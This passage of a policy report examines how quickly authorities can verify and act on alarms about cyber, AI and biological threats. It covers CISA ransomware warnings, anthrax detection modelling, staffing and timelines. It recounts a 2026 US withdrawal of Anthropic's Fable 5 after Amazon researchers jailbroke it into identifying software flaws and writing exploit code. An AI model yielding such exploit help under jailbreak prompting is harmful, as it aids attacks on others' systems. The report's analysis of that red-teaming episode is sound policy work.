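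Warnings cost little and can be sent quickly. CISA says that ransomware groups often wait hours to days between entering a network and stealing or locking its data, and since late 2022 it has used that gap to warn victims. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the agency has sent more than 4,300 warnings and potentially prevented $9 billion in damage. That estimate, about $2 million per warning, depends on guesses about what the intruders would have done. A Sophos researcher quoted in Cybersecurity Dive cautions that a warning helps only if the organisation trusts it and acts quickly.

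The programme also depended on very few people. Rankiteo's *CISA’s Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative Faces Disruption After Key Staffer’s Departure* (2025) reports that a single employee, David Stern, handled the notifications, including more than 2,100 in 2024. Stern left in December 2025 after refusing a forced transfer to another agency.

No authority can reverse the release of an open-weight model. If someone later discovers that the model gives dangerous help with biology, a government can only protect the likely targets, for example by telling DNA suppliers which orders to watch for. Any check on such a model therefore has to finish before release.

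A deploying country has most of these powers at home. It can arrest a suspect or distribute medicines, but it usually needs a foreign developer's cooperation to suspend an account. It may also lose access to a model through a decision it had no part in, as many countries did in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners to use in defending computer systems. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw both.

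| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
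| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The trigger was a jailbreak found in testing, and no related attack was known. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak but also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

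The order used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

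Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Both apply only if access to a model counts as an export. But a user who sends a question and reads the answer never receives the model's parameters, and Commerce's earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

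In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair process set out in law. The government's letter had not explained the security concern.

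Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested the findings on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same exploit. In an open letter covered by SC Media, more than 100 security specialists also asked the government to lift the order. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

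Officials disagreed. One told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and a source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* thought it prudent to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. The government ran its own tests but has not published them. The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak added little danger, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

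### The price of acting first

The government took just over a day to get from Amazon's call to the shutdown, then 18 days to decide the models could return. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes talks between Anthropic and many agencies. Commerce's AI centre and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. The final version blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

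Acting before verification can still be the right choice. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that acting now would prevent compared with waiting, and C the cost of acting needlessly. Acting now is better when qH > (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (H + C)

Suspending an account might cost an innocent user $1,000 if the alarm is false and prevent $1 million of harm if it is real, so suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a real alarm is above 0.1%. Withdrawing a popular model might cost $500 million if the alarm is false and prevent $1 billion of harm otherwise, so the chance would have to exceed 33%. In the section on false alarms, about 8% of the alarms that passed the independent second check were real. That would justify suspending the accounts but not withdrawing the model.

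These amounts are invented, and H depends on what attackers could do instead. If they could switch to another model with the same ability, withdrawal might prevent only $50 million of harm, and the chance would have to exceed 91%. Anthropic's tests on weaker models therefore mattered to the decision, but the company finished them only after the shutdown.

Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its staff could have searched those records for anyone using the technique, which would have disrupted far fewer people.

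Defenders lost access to the models they had used to find flaws, while attackers kept all their other tools. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find every connection and switch to another model. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations, so foreign defenders had to wait longer. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists the episode among government actions that could damage its business.

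The episode may also discourage reporting. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that reporting it to the government could get the model taken off the market, which raises L in the previous section's inequality. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. The government did not always use an order; it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

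Hersman calls the June response a "pickup game" in which government and industry invented the rules as they went along, and adds that biology has no established channel for sharing such information. Anthropic has proposed a common score for jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack and how easily others could find it. Agreed scores could shorten verification if someone other than the developer can check them.

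### What a day is worth after an anthrax release

A health department faces the same choice between speed and certainty when it decides whether to hand out antibiotics. McBrien, Kleinman and colleagues (2010) estimated how many lives depend on the day of that decision in *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks*. They simulated 1,095 attacks, three for each day of 2003, in which a crop-dusting aeroplane released anthrax spores over eastern Massachusetts, home to about 2.5 million people. They then added the simulated patients to real clinic records.

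In the model, antibiotics always protect people who have inhaled spores but still feel well. Six out of seven people with early symptoms survive if treated. Everyone who reaches the severe final phase dies, even with treatment. Delay therefore leads to more deaths because people progress to later stages before they are treated.

Detection in any of the first three days saved about 1,400 lives compared with detection on day nine. After that, each day of delay mattered more, and waiting from day four to day five led to more deaths than waiting from day one to day two. In the simulations described earlier, doctors recognised anthrax after about four days. Software set to raise frequent alarms detected it about a day sooner, around the time when each day of delay starts to matter more.

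McBrien and colleagues assumed that treatment began as soon as the system raised an alarm, but in practice health departments must first verify the alarm and distribute the drugs. US planners aim to deliver the first supplies from the national stockpile within 12 hours and to reach a whole city within 48 hours. If doctors detect the release on day four, and verification takes one day and distribution takes two, the last people get their pills on day seven. Verification and distribution therefore use up some of the most valuable days for treatment.

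A false alarm would be expensive too. By the study's figures, giving 2.5 million people a 60-day course would cost about $1.6 billion in 2006 dollars, and 7,500 of them would have severe side effects. If investigators could locate the release, so that only 40% of the population needed treatment, both numbers would fall by 60%. The full cost is an upper limit, because officials would stop the treatment once they realised the alarm was false.

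The researchers then used lives saved to judge seven detection rules. An ordinary sensitivity score gives equal credit for finding an attack on day two or day eight. Theirs replaced it with

weighted sensitivity = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

where N is the number of simulated attacks and w is the share of avoidable deaths that detection prevented in each one, or zero if the rule missed the attack. Suppose one rule finds 90% of attacks but only on day eight, when 10% of the avoidable deaths are still preventable. Another finds 60% of attacks on day three, when 90% are. The first scores 0.09 and the second 0.54, although the first has the higher sensitivity.

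The ranking of the seven detection rules depended on whether the researchers weighted detections by timeliness alone or by lives saved. One rule that used single days of data came last by timeliness but second by lives saved. The ranking also depended on how many false alarms they tolerated. A forecasting rule did best across all settings, but when they considered only settings with at most one false alarm every ten days, it did relatively poorly and a rule that searched for local clusters over up to three days did best. A health department should therefore compare rules by the lives saved at the false-alarm rate its staff can handle.

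### Experts who take months to hire

Verification takes longer when the people who could do it work elsewhere. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study published by the research organisation LawAI, found that most people with the technical skills for an AI emergency work outside the US government. In a crisis, the government would need them within days or weeks, but even its expedited hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year.

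Each route also excludes some experts. One lets the government borrow staff from universities and share the cost, but not from companies, where many of the experts work. Another covers company staff but bars them from work that regular employees already do. Experts who own shares in an AI developer may have a conflict of interest, and few would sell those shares for a job lasting a month.

In June 2026 Anthropic supplied the experts. It sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Anthropic had a strong incentive to help because its product was offline. A developer might be slower to help if an investigation could show that it had missed an attack, and the government would need its own specialists to check the developer's answers.

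A reserve of trained people could clear the kind of backlog described in the section on false alarms, whereas staff hired after the crisis began would arrive months too late. Suppose five government specialists can each assess one case a day, and a crisis brings eight cases a day. If five reservists joined them after three days, the ten of them would clear the backlog of nine cases in less than five days while keeping up with new cases.

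The LawAI study recommends such a reserve of experts from all sectors who already have clearances and train together regularly. It also suggests paying specialist contractors to stay on call. A small country could do the same with a few university researchers and a signed contract, which would cost far less than a permanent team.

### What exercises have tested

Governments have held few public exercises on AI-enabled attacks, and the best-known American ones did not measure response speed. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour exercise on a security incident involving AI, and it held a second exercise that September. The main published result was a playbook for sharing information. It did not include timings for each decision.

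In May 2000, US officials practised responding to a fictional release of plague in Denver. They ran into two problems that better detection would not have solved. They made important decisions on conference calls with dozens of participants, which slowed them down. Supplies from the national stockpile reached the city, but the organisers then struggled to get the medicine to people.

An exercise on AI misuse could extend the planted test cases described earlier to several organisations. The organisers could plant a suspicious account at a developer and a matching trace at a hospital, then record whom each organisation called and when someone acted. The exercise should include a false alarm, because a team that knows every alarm is real will act faster than it would in practice.

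### Four timelines

Few cases have measurements for every part of the delay, so the four examples below combine measured figures with assumptions. "Measured" means someone recorded the time in real cases, and "modelled" means someone calculated it.

| | Data theft | Espionage | Biological planning | Release of a contagious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to first trace | 0 hours (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) | 0 days (assumed) | 5 days (assumed) |
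| Trace to alarm | 1 hour (assumed) | 121 days (measured total of 122, less the assumed first day) | 28 days (assumed, from cases lasting "several weeks") | 1 day (measured total of 6, less the assumed first 5) |
| Alarm to verification | 2 hours (assumed) | 10 days (measured at a developer, assumed for a victim) | 14 days (assumed) | 1 day (assumed, from a measured notification time of under a day) |
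| Verification to action | 1 hour (assumed) | 2 days (assumed) | 10 days (assumed) | 8 days (measured in natural outbreaks) |
| Total delay | 4 hours | 134 days | 52 days | 15 days |
| Intervention window | 3 hours (measured in one intrusion) | 30 days (assumed) | 84 days (assumed) | About 12 days (modelled) |
| Time left after verification | None | None | 42 days | About 5 days |
| In time? | No | No | Yes | No |

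In the data theft, a person spends two of the three available hours checking the alarm. If software cancelled the suspicious login as soon as it raised the alarm, the response would come after about an hour. False alarms would sometimes force an employee to log in again, which is a minor inconvenience by the test above. Calling a government agency would mainly help the next victim.

Defenders have months to respond to spies, but nearly all of that time passes between the first trace and the alarm, so halving the ten-day investigation would make no practical difference. A pooled warning like the one described earlier could reach the victim on day 18. If the victim took two days to check it and two to remove the intruders, the response would end on day 22, inside the 30-day window. That window assumes that the spies take the most valuable files first. If they instead copied equally valuable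 material at a steady rate for a year, half of it would still be safe at about day 183, and even the slow response would prevent most of the theft.

In the biological plan, the group needs 12 weeks from its first harmful request to produce a usable agent. The developer's alarm leaves enough time to act if someone qualified is available to assess it. If the government first had to spend 90 days hiring that person, the total would rise from 52 days to 142 and the group would release the agent first, so verification matters most here. The example also assumes that the developer reports its concern, which no current law requires, and that the group does not use an open-weight model.

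As in the earlier example, the contagious agent infects 100 people at the start, and infections double every 3.5 days. Suppose health workers can trace contacts effectively until about 1,000 people are infected, which happens shortly before day 12. The response is complete on day 15, when almost 2,000 are infected. Saving a day at any stage helps equally, because infections depend only on the total delay. The eight-day response offers the largest saving, since nobody can shorten the incubation period and the alarm and its verification together take only two days. Cutting the response to four days, with trained contact tracers and supplies already in place, would complete it on day 11, with about 880 people infected.
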